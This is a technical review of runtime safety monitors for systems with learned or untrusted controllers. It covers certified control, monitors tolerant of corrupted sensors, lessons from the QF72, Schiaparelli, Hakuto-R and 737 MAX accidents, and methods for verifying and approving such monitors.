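In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that a monitor with its own perception is enough for a self-driving car. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions, but they argue that a monitor that does its own perception can achieve only two of these. In snow, for example, lidar beams reflect off flakes just in front of the car. A simple monitor that counts every close reflection as an obstacle will stop the car for snow, while one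 that ignores scattered reflections may also ignore a fallen branch. Software that can tell the two apart is likely to be too complex to verify.

One approach relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The untrusted controller selects sensor readings that justify its proposed action and sends them to the monitor as a certificate. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave readings out but cannot alter or invent them.

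To continue straight ahead, the controller submits lidar points spread across the lane. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. Each point is evidence that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the gaps are at most 10 cm in each direction, any closer obstacle more than 10 cm wide and 10 cm high would have blocked at least one beam.

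The controller can use any method to remove snowflakes, because removing them leaves only small gaps. If it wrongly removes a branch, the gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. When the way was clear, the monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti, and it rejected those from a controller modified to ignore the cables.

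Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The controller software had 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them in two general-purpose libraries, so most of the reduction in trusted code comes from excluding those libraries.

The lidar experiment did not include signatures, so a faulty controller could have altered the readings. Adding them looks practical, since signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a simple scheme. The monitor can also miss a tall, thin pole, because it only rules out obstacles that exceed the minimum size in both directions. A bug that prevents the controller from producing a good certificate will stop the car even on a clear road.

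Certified control removes the need to trust the controller's software, but not the need to trust the sensors. If a faulty lidar reports distances that are too long, its signed readings will support a false certificate.

### Checking lane lines and train signs

Lane lines are harder to certify because they are a convention, not a physical barrier. In Jackson and colleagues' lane study, the certificate contains a camera image and the two lines the controller found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are one lane apart, and match bright edges in the image.

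This monitor caught several wrong lane detections in recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Openpilot corrected all of them within seconds. The check failed when queueing cars hid the lines, and once when a line was badly faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for driving.

Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. The monitor rejected the one such image that Jackson and colleagues tried, but they acknowledge that another could pass. They therefore added lidar points along each line and had the monitor check that these points lay on the ground. In one test, a strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform looked like a normal lane in the camera image, but the new monitor rejected them.

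However, that monitor accepts without proof the controller's calculation of where the ground is. If the controller mistakes a raised surface for the ground, the monitor will too, because the two share a model of the world even though their code is separate.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies the idea to three German railway signs that differ mainly in the angle of their markings. One means stop and the other two allow a train to pass. A network finds and classifies the sign, and a checker then looks for two shapes of similar size at the expected angle. The table shows results for three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs.

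| Network | False detections without checker | False detections with checker | Correct detections without checker | Correct detections with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The checker removed nearly all false detections but also 10% to 15% of the correct ones. With the nano network, the share of signs found fell from 58% to 50%. Rejecting a correct "proceed" sign only delays the train, but rejecting a correct stop sign removes an instruction to stop. A designer should therefore use the checker only for signs that allow movement, or make the train stop whenever the checker rejects a sign.

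The checker can't help with signs that the network never detected, which were 39% to 48% of the total in these deliberately degraded images. Roßbach and Leuschel made the images by pasting distorted copies of a few signs onto footage from trains, so results on real tracks may differ. They have not yet verified the checker's code.

### When a monitor may use a network's output

Perception Simplex sometimes brakes for a harmless obstacle in the next lane because it has no information about where the lanes are. A neural network could supply that information, but safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of the trusted part of a system. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes conditions under which the trusted part could use such outputs.

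One method represents the system as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread in that direction. The monitor may use a network output if no path of arrows connects it, in either direction, to the obstacle detector that the monitor checks. Lane detection can meet this condition. The monitor may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the monitor. The method also excludes outputs calculated from the detector's results, since these would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

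Under these rules, a fault in the obstacle detector cannot by itself cause a collision. The proof assumes that the graph shows every way a fault can spread and that lane detection is correct. The guarantee for the car also requires that the sensors work, the obstacles are stationary, and the speed and conditions are within Perception Simplex's limits.

*Synergistic Simplex* defends the assumption about lanes by comparing it with the assumption that the brakes work. A self-driving car needs correct lane positions anyway, but using them in the monitor adds a risk. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, Perception Simplex would still brake, while the *Synergistic Simplex* monitor might ignore the obstacle because it appears to be in another lane.

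Suppose a lane fault causes a crash by itself 10% of the time and misleads the monitor 50% of the time, while a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time if the monitor doesn't intervene. When both faults occur together, the paper's formulas give a crash probability of 10% with Perception Simplex, 32.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 55% without a monitor.

How often lane and obstacle errors coincide depends on what the two outputs share. In the test system, a single network, TransFuser++, produced both from the same camera and lidar. They count as independent because neither is computed from the other, but a dirty lens or a flaw in the network's shared layers could corrupt both.

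In simulation, the researchers made the car fail to detect an obstacle in the next lane. The car completed its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and in seven of ten with the new monitor, without any collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a monitor and stopped safely every time with either monitor. The researchers assumed that the lane detector worked in all these runs, so they did not test the added risk.

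The monitor can also report a missed obstacle to the planner, so that the car can go around it instead of stopping. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish its route in 29 of 39 runs. Because the monitor checks the new plan before accepting it, this link doesn't require trust in the network.

### How many corrupted measurements a monitor can tolerate

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a monitor can still work if some of its measurements are false. It considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell, the area served by one base station. The monitor relies partly on reports from handsets, and an attacker may own some of those handsets. Signatures don't solve this problem, because they prove where a report came from but not that it is true.

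Suppose up to q measurement channels may carry arbitrary values and the monitor doesn't know which. Al-Eryani considers a monitor that leaves the main controller in charge as long as the system is within a set operating region. Without noise or switching delay, this monitor can guarantee safety if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining readings over time and the system's equations still allow only one value for the safety-relevant quantity. This condition is also necessary if the main controller can drive the system into the states that the remaining channels cannot reveal.

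A monitor can tolerate q corrupted position sensors only if at least one sensor remains after any 2q are removed. Three sensors meet this condition when one is corrupted, because the two accurate sensors agree and the majority reading is correct. Four sensors don't meet it when two are corrupted. If the readings are 0, 0, 5 and 5 m, a monitor can't tell which pair is wrong. Tolerating two corrupted sensors therefore takes five sensors, and tolerating q takes 2q + 1.

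The monitor needs to determine only what matters for safety. In Al-Eryani's model, which has six cells in a ring and eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load.

When the condition fails, the monitor cannot guarantee both safety and uninterrupted operation, however much computing power it has. A cautious monitor can still preserve safety by computing every state consistent with the readings and switching to the fallback if any of them is too close to danger. It will sometimes switch unnecessarily, and an attacker may be able to trigger these switches at will. Such switching is acceptable only if the fallback is safe to use at any time.

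The result is weaker when the measurements are noisy. If the noise has a known bound, the cautious monitor remains safe, but it avoids unnecessary switching only if the remaining channels determine the safety-relevant quantity precisely enough. If the noise is Gaussian, safety can fail whenever the monitor's residual test wrongly rules out the true state.

A monitor can sometimes tolerate many more corrupted channels if it has some channels it can trust. Al-Eryani's ring has six handset channels and a varying number of counters that the base stations calculate themselves. With three counters, the monitor can tolerate two corrupted channels if any of the nine might be corrupted. If only the handset channels can be corrupted, it can tolerate all six, because the three counters are enough to determine the load in every cell and the monitor can ignore the handsets. With only two counters, it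 can tolerate one corrupted channel, whether or not the counters can be trusted.

These numbers come from a linear model of one small network, under the assumption that the set of corrupted channels doesn't change over time. But the theorem allows a corrupted channel to carry any value, so it also applies to accidental errors, and engineers can use the same count for a learned estimator.

A fault limit for a monitor that votes among redundant estimates has to count corrupted channels, because one fault can corrupt several. A vote among five position estimates can tolerate two wrong ones, but if three of the five come from networks that use the same camera, one dirty lens may corrupt three. In the 2020 taxiing demonstration, a single vision error could have corrupted the GPS, vision and inertial monitors because they passed position estimates to one another. Three independent channels would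 have been enough to outvote one faulty source.

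## Four failures of conventional monitoring in aircraft and spacecraft

Fixed monitors have protected aircraft and spacecraft for decades, and accident investigations show how their rules behave outside simulation. Conventional sensors and software produced every wrong value in the four cases described here, and none of the four systems used a learned estimator.

The lessons about rules still apply to learned estimators, because a rule that compares numbers works the same way whatever produced them, but the failure rates don't carry over. A sensor fault that defeats a monitor may occur once in decades, whereas aircraft using TaxiNet left the runway in 9.1% of simulated runs, so a neural network would probably expose a gap in its monitor much sooner. A few accidents also can't show how often monitors succeed, because successes seldom lead to investigations.

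### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011). The computers had responded to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls.

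Three units each supplied a reading, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. They did not use the middle of the three values because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, where sideways airflow can mislead both. If either of the first two readings strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next average without checking it. They rejected a unit for the rest of the flight only if its reading stayed wrong for more than a second.

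Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in simulation:

| Time since first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| From 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so unit 1 stayed in use. At 26 degrees, two protective functions together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. A rate limit that normally kept sudden jumps out of the calculation now slowed the return to the correct value. The second spike outlasted the hold by only about 0.4 seconds, but the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

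Different teams had programmed each computer's two channels from the same specification, so both channels contained the flaw. The channels sampled the readings at slightly different moments and therefore disagreed during the pitch-down, so another computer took over the elevators. That computer followed the same rule, and a second, weaker pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first.

Airbus added the hold after a test flight in 1991, when an earlier version of the software rejected the correct sensor on the left because both sensors on the right were temporarily wrong. It set the hold to 1.2 seconds, the longest time it thought the aircraft could manoeuvre on an old value. The software therefore had to take a fresh reading at the end of each hold, which could let bad data in.

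The ATSB knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is a rate of about 3.6 events per 100 million hours, within the limit of 10 that regulators set for a failure this severe. With only one event, though, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 17. The gap stayed hidden for so long partly because the spikes were rare. Investigators found only three occurrences of the fault in 128 million hours of unit operation. A network whose output spiked several times an hour would test such a rule far more often.

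The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* reports that Airbus removed the hold. The new software checks whether the three readings agree and whether any unit's readings oscillate, and it rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016. A sensor measured how fast the lander was rotating, and software added up these rates to track its orientation. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag.

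While the flag was on, the software assumed a constant rotation at the sensor's maximum rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The inquiry's report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), puts the resulting error at about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was nearly upside down. Engineers had believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that preflight simulations had exceeded, that would have added an error of only about 2 degrees. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor from its supplier.

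The error became critical once the radar switched on. The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance reading by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical. For a distance of 4 km, this gives an altitude of 4 km when the beam points straight down, but −3.9 km when the angle is 165 degrees. Nothing on board checked whether the altitude was plausible.

Another check compared the radar with the rotation and acceleration sensors and found that they disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had expected any disagreement to come from the radar, and they knew that the lander could not land without it. So after the time limit, the software used the radar anyway and combined its correct distance with the wrong orientation.

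Because the calculated altitude was below ground level, the software released the parachute and then shut down the thrusters after 3 seconds instead of about 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at 540 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

Since the lander was lost, the fixes were recommendations for the next one. Tolker-Nielsen called for checks that altitude is never negative and never drops from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. The software's response to a failed check matters just as much, because replacing the negative altitude with zero would have satisfied the first check and still released the parachute. A falling lander can't stop and wait for help, so the inquiry also recommended backup modes for landing with degraded information. It suggested that the radar could have shown which way was down.

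### Hakuto-R Mission 1

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft inside the Moon's Atlas crater. The lander estimated its altitude from its measured motion and a laser rangefinder, and the two sources agreed during the early descent. When the lander crossed the crater rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount.

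The rangefinder was right, but a gate in the software rejected altitude readings too far from the lander's own estimate, as ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains. The software treated the jump in measured altitude as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, when its estimated altitude was zero but its true altitude was about 5 km.

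At 1 m/s, the remaining descent would have taken about 83 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel first and crashed at more than 100 m/s, SpaceNews reports. A lander at zero altitude cannot keep descending, so software that compared the estimated altitude with the time spent descending could have detected a contradiction and then tried the rangefinder again.

The gate was meant to guard against a broken rangefinder. ispace originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, where a 3 km jump would have suggested a fault. It moved the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. An operator could make the same mistake by moving a camera-guided aircraft to a new airport and keeping the gate thresholds from the old one.

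For its next missions, ispace promised software changes and broader simulations. Its second lander crashed in June 2025, but that accident did not test how the new software would respond to a cliff. ispace (2025) attributes the crash to an anomaly in the rangefinder, which was a different model from the one on the first lander. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #228*, the rangefinder gave correct readings only from about 1 km above the surface, too late for the lander to slow down. ispace had feared a rangefinder failure when it designed the original gate, but a gate can only discard bad readings, and the lander still needed good ones. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* reports that the company planned to spend about $10 million more on a sturdier landing system and further tests.

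### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. In October 2018, a false reading triggered it on Lion Air flight 610, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

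The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that one bad sensor could have such a large effect because MCAS's movements of the stabiliser could add up. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots moved it back with their electric trim switches, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds after they released the switches. Each new command started from the stabiliser's current position, so if the pilots undid only 1 degree each time, three full activations would leave it 4.5 degrees from where it started. Eventually, pulling back on the control column could no longer compensate.

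After the first crash, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure for pilots. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, so the FAA concluded that an average crew could handle it. The second crash came four months after the order. Pilots were in effect the monitor, and they had to diagnose the fault amid several other warnings. An alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

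As part of the repair, the software now compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The FAA says Boeing based this threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft.

For smaller differences, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. If the previous output was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 8, the output stays at 3. The output can rise only as far as the lower of the two readings, so one sensor that reads too high cannot raise it. A sensor that reads too low can keep MCAS from acting, but that error is less dangerous.

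The other layers apply even if both sensors are wrong. MCAS can move the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and by at most 2.5 degrees. A separate limit disables MCAS before the stabiliser moves so far that the pilots can't hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. These limits also matter after an electrical fault in one sensor, because MCAS then keeps running on the other sensor with nothing to compare it against.

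Disabling MCAS is acceptable because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) argues in reply to critics who wanted more redundancy. Boeing could therefore use a strict comparison without worrying much about false rejections, but the designers of the two landers could not.

### Four types of monitor failure

The main errors in these accidents fall into four types:

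- **Bad data accepted:** the A330's computers used a false angle of attack.
- **Good data rejected:** Hakuto-R's software discarded a correct altitude.
- **No check:** Schiaparelli's software acted on an impossible altitude.
- **Too much authority:** MCAS could move the stabiliser too far on the word of one sensor.

The types overlap, since MCAS also accepted bad data, but they need different fixes. A stricter gate might have helped the A330 but would not have helped Hakuto-R.

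The two landers followed nearly opposite rules when their sources disagreed. Schiaparelli's software started using the radar again after a few seconds because the lander could not land without it, while Hakuto-R's software excluded the rangefinder. Schiaparelli's rule might have saved Hakuto-R. In both cases, the designers had prepared for a faulty distance sensor, but the sensor was correct. Neither lander used a third source to decide which one was wrong.

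The authority of the automatic commands explains much of the difference in outcome between the two aircraft types. Both the A330 and the 737 MAX pushed the nose down because of falsely high angle-of-attack values. On the A330, the command was limited in size and ended within seconds, and the aircraft lost 690 feet. The aircraft also had plenty of height, but Airbus later simulated the fault just above 500 feet at approach speed, where only one of the two protective functions would act. The simulated aircraft lost less than 100 feet even without any pilot response. On the 737 MAX, the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had put it, and the next activation could move it further.

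### Whether proving the code correct would have helped

For these four systems, a proof that the code met its specification would probably have succeeded without preventing the accidents.

Airbus had written the A330's functional requirements in a formal language and automatically generated much of the code from them. The ATSB found that the pitch-down commands were consistent with the system's designed logic. Schiaparelli's software also performed as expected, according to Tolker-Nielsen. It reproduced a sign error in its specification, though this made no difference to the crash. The original MCAS design explicitly allowed repeated activation. The evidence is less clear for Hakuto-R, because ispace first said that the software had not performed as expected. But according to SpaceNews, ispace's chief technology officer later told reporters that the fault lay in the requirements the company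 had given Draper, the software's developer.

A proof could have helped if it had tested a different requirement, one about what a fault can do to the machine:

| System | Requirement that would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|
| A330 | No output from a single unit can trigger a nose-down command |
| Schiaparelli | An error in one sensor cannot release the parachute kilometres above the ground |
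| Hakuto-R | The software keeps using a correct rangefinder over all terrain on the route |
| 737 MAX | One sensor cannot move the stabiliser further than the control column can counteract |

The requirements for the A330 and the 737 MAX are limits on influence. Airbus had assumed its algorithm could withstand any problem in a single unit, but the ATSB found no evidence that Airbus had formally stated this assumption in the specification or safety assessment. The investigators doubted that stating it would have led to more analysis. They also thought the automated methods available in 2011 would probably have missed two spikes a specific time apart, because those methods started from known kinds of equipment failure.

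That objection is weaker against a proof that lets the faulty unit output anything, since nobody then has to anticipate the spikes. The computers checked the readings 25 times a second, so the false value got through after a sequence of only about 31 readings. The ATSB concluded that systematically examining all inputs, especially at the transitions between the algorithm's modes, would probably have found the flaw.

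Hakuto-R's requirement is harder to prove because it depends on the terrain as well as the software. Engineers could have proved it for the original landing site, but the proof would no longer have applied once ispace chose the crater.

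## How monitors are verified and approved

Proving a requirement is only part of getting a monitor approved. An engineer has to support four separate claims:

- The rule keeps a mathematical model of the machine safe.
- The code carries out the rule.
- The code finishes on time, and the untrusted software cannot disturb it.
- The real machine and its surroundings match the model.

Consider a simple monitor that halts a taxiing aircraft if

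|estimated offset| + error bound > limit

The runway edge is 10 m from the centreline. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². A conventional source, such as a satellite receiver, supplies the aircraft's offset from the centreline with an error of at most 2 m.

### Proving the rule for a model

The limit has to be well below 10 m because the aircraft needs room to stop. The monitor checks the offset every 0.1 seconds, the calculation takes up to 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. The aircraft can therefore travel 2.5 m before it starts to brake and another 6.25 m while braking. If it never points more than 30 degrees away from the centreline, it moves sideways by at most half of the total distance, or 4.4 m. With a limit of 5.5 m, the aircraft stops no more than 9.9 m from the centreline. The error bound is 2 m, so the monitor acts at an estimated offset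 of 3.5 m.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) makes this kind of argument with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software and the physical motion it controls. The engineer has to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true through every control cycle and implies safety. For the taxiing aircraft, the invariant could be that the aircraft can still stop before the edge.

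Such a proof applies only to a machine that behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also derive a check that runs during operation and raises an alarm if the model could not have produced the latest measurements. For example, if the brakes slowed the aircraft at only 1 m/s², its speed readings would fall more slowly than the model allows.

Sensor noise makes this check harder because the monitor has no access to the true values. It can only check whether some true value close to the first reading could have led to one close to the second. This lenient test is enough because the proof done in advance requires the controller to keep the system safe for every true value consistent with a reading.

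Comparing only consecutive readings misses slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, a sensor measures another aircraft's constant speed with an error of up to 0.1, so two readings can differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would pass each comparison, although no constant speed fits all four. Their improved monitor tracks the range of speeds that fit every reading so far. The first reading allows speeds from 0.4 to 0.6, the second narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.6, and the third leaves only 0.6. The fourth rules out 0.6, so the monitor raises an alarm.

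This works like the interval observer in the second section and also assumes that the sensor error never exceeds its bound. Mitsch and Platzer assume that other software has already removed faulty readings. Their recovery theorem for physical departures from the model also assumes that the fallback acts from the moment the departure begins. A real monitor can detect a departure only after it begins, so a designer has to add a margin for the delay.

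Mitsch and Platzer produced monitors for models of aircraft, a water tank, trains, road traffic and a ground robot. In simulations of three of these systems, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With noisy sensors, 6% of the steps that the water-tank monitor passed departed from the model. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees safety but not the detection of every departure.

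The robot's monitor for noisy sensors contained 10,980 arithmetic and logical operators because the automatic simplification ran out of time, compared with 275 in the version for imperfect actuators. The larger formula is too long to check by eye, so confidence in it depends on the proof software.

### Contracts between components

The taxiing proof relies on the receiver, the monitor and the brakes, which may come from different suppliers. Each therefore needs a contract, as in the 2020 taxiing demonstration. The receiver's contract guarantees an error of at most 2 m. The monitor's contract assumes that bound and guarantees a halt command within 0.1 seconds of a reading that breaks the limit. The brakes' contract guarantees full braking 0.3 seconds after the command.

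Software can then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee. If the brake supplier guaranteed only 0.5 seconds, the aircraft could drift another half metre sideways and stop 10.4 m from the centreline. The contract check would reveal this before anyone built the system.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that contracts for learned components also state units, coordinate systems, how long an output stays valid and how the component reports an unknown result. It stresses that writing down a property does not prove that the component has it. For example, an engineer can write "error at most 2 m" in TaxiNet's contract without any proof that TaxiNet meets that limit.

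### From the rule to running code

The taxiing rule fits on one line, but a programmer can still get it wrong. "Halt if the sum exceeds 5.5" and "continue only if the sum is at most 5.5" are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but a failed receiver may output the special value "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, both comparisons are then false, so the first version would let the aircraft continue and the second would halt it.

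Monitor languages reduce the amount of code that people write by hand. In RTLola, an engineer describes the monitor as equations over streams of data:

input offset

output worst := abs(offset) + 2.0

trigger worst > 5.5 "halt"

A compiler turns these equations into a program. NASA's Copilot works similarly and generates C code. R2U2 checks formulas about timing, such as "a halt command follows within 0.2 seconds", and can run on a separate programmable chip.

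*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that RTLola has formally verified compilers and guaranteed limits on memory. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output computes what the equations define. It would not catch a typing error in the equations, such as 55 instead of 5.5, or the "not a number" problem that the trigger above has if the compiler translates it literally.

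### Monitors for imprecise sensors

Adding a fixed error bound is simple when a sensor measures the offset directly, but harder when the monitor has to add up many velocity or acceleration readings, each with its own error. Krsmanović and colleagues note that Copilot and most similar tools do not account for measurement error, so their verdicts can seem more certain than the measurements justify.

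*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) addresses sensor errors with RLola, a version of RTLola that tracks them. RLola represents a sensor's unknown constant offset by the same symbol in each reading, so subtracting one reading from another removes it. The simplest approach, replacing each reading with a range, loses information about errors that readings share. Suppose a position sensor has a constant offset of up to 0.5 m and reads 3.0 m, then 3.4 m. If the offset is the only error, the movement is exactly 0.4 m, but subtracting the ranges gives anywhere from −0.6 m to 1.4 m.

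Random errors require a new symbol for every reading. At ten readings a second, a ten-minute taxi would add 6,000 symbols. A monitor with fixed memory has to merge them by replacing the set of possible states with a simpler set that contains all of those states and may also contain some impossible ones. Both sets are zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides.

The user chooses how much of the range must lie beyond the limit before the monitor raises an alarm. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that for any setting up to 50%, merging never suppresses an alarm that the exact calculation would have raised. However, a setting of 50% ignores the error bound, because the alarm then depends only on whether the middle of the range is beyond the limit. The taxiing rule corresponds to a setting of zero.

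Finkbeiner and colleagues tested several merging methods on a simulated robot that calculated its position from noisy acceleration readings. The false alarm rate was 2.5% with the best method and 6.6% with the crudest, which replaces the set with a box. In a timing test, every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

Krsmanović and colleagues found that switching between merging methods worked much better than using one throughout. Their monitor had to raise an alarm if a simulated robot arm entered a forbidden region. At one memory limit, the best single method gave false alarms in 29.7% of the cases without a violation. A version that predicted the next few readings and chose among four methods at each step reduced this to 1.8%. Small neural networks trained to imitate these choices, with the prediction method used when they disagreed, did almost as well and ran much faster.

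All four methods produce a set that contains every possible state, so the networks do not weaken the guarantee. A bad choice can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation, and the monitors missed none in about 700,000 checks. The guarantee still requires correct bounds on the sensor errors and code that does not let rounding shrink the sets.

### Timing and isolation

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives a general timing condition for monitors that look ahead. If the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. One ε covers the time the check takes, and the other covers the wait for the next result. In the taxiing proof, ε is the 0.1 seconds allowed for the calculation and h is the 2.8 seconds needed to engage the brakes and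 stop, so each check must cover the next 3 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks a control barrier function that is itself a neural network. Proving such a function correct for every state often takes too much computation, so the monitor proves it only for the states the machine could reach in the next few seconds. At 100 grid points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional state space would take a trillion points, while covering a single path would take about 100. The guarantee holds only if every proof finishes on time.

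Measured running times are weak evidence that every check will finish in time. Krsmanović and colleagues report the time within which 99% of their monitor's steps finished. At ten checks a second, one check every ten seconds would take longer on average. Engineers of critical systems therefore calculate a worst-case running time from the code and the processor, which is practical only if the code is simple.

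Other software can also delay the monitor or overwrite its memory. Nesti and colleagues' hypervisor addresses this by separating the network from the monitor, and running the monitor on its own chip separates them further. Designers can guard against a monitor crash by making the brakes engage unless the monitor sends a new signal to continue in every cycle. This suits a taxiing aircraft but not one that has just touched down.

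### Testing the assumptions

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt signals, delay messages or stop programs in an assembled system to see how it responds. For the taxiing monitor, they could shift the measured offset by 4 m, freeze it or replace it with "not a number". They could also delay the calculation by 0.2 seconds or shut down the monitor. These tests can expose mistakes in the code, timing and wiring, including some that a proof about the rule would not cover.

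Fault injection tests only the kinds of fault that engineers think to inject. The A330's flaw required two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart, so injecting single spikes would never have revealed it. If engineers had injected pairs of half-second spikes at random intervals of up to a minute, roughly one pair in 120 would have exposed the flaw, and a few hundred tests would probably have been enough.

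These tests also cannot show that the receiver's error stays below 2 m in service. Showing that requires recordings that include an independent measurement of position, made at the airports and in the conditions where the aircraft will operate. A check like Mitsch and Platzer's can detect weak brakes during operation, but not a map that puts the runway edge in the wrong place.

An engineer can also choose the wrong property to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300, American Airlines flight 903, that stalled in 1997. A monitor worked as specified when it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

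In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, yet the system still classified it as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole aircraft is safe, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual components.

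### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's bound turns an engineer's confidence in a monitor into a failure probability. Suppose the main controller fails dangerously on 1 demand in 10,000, where a demand is a situation in which it has to act correctly. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most

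1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

An engineer cannot multiply two ordinary failure rates in this way, because a difficult situation can make both failures more likely. Imperfection is a fixed property of the monitor, so a difficult situation does not make it more likely.

The controller's failure rate can be measured, and showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure. TaxiNet's rate would be far above that limit, since it left the runway in 9.1% of simulated 30-second runs. If each run counts as one demand, the best guarantee possible with the same monitor would be one undetected failure in about 92 hours of taxiing.

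The probability that the monitor is imperfect is mostly a matter of judgement. To establish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from experience alone, an engineer would need about 3,000 comparable monitors, all known to be perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how the record of similar earlier systems can support such a claim. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component. A correct proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. If a test reveals one dangerous failure, the monitor is certainly imperfect and the bound offers no benefit.

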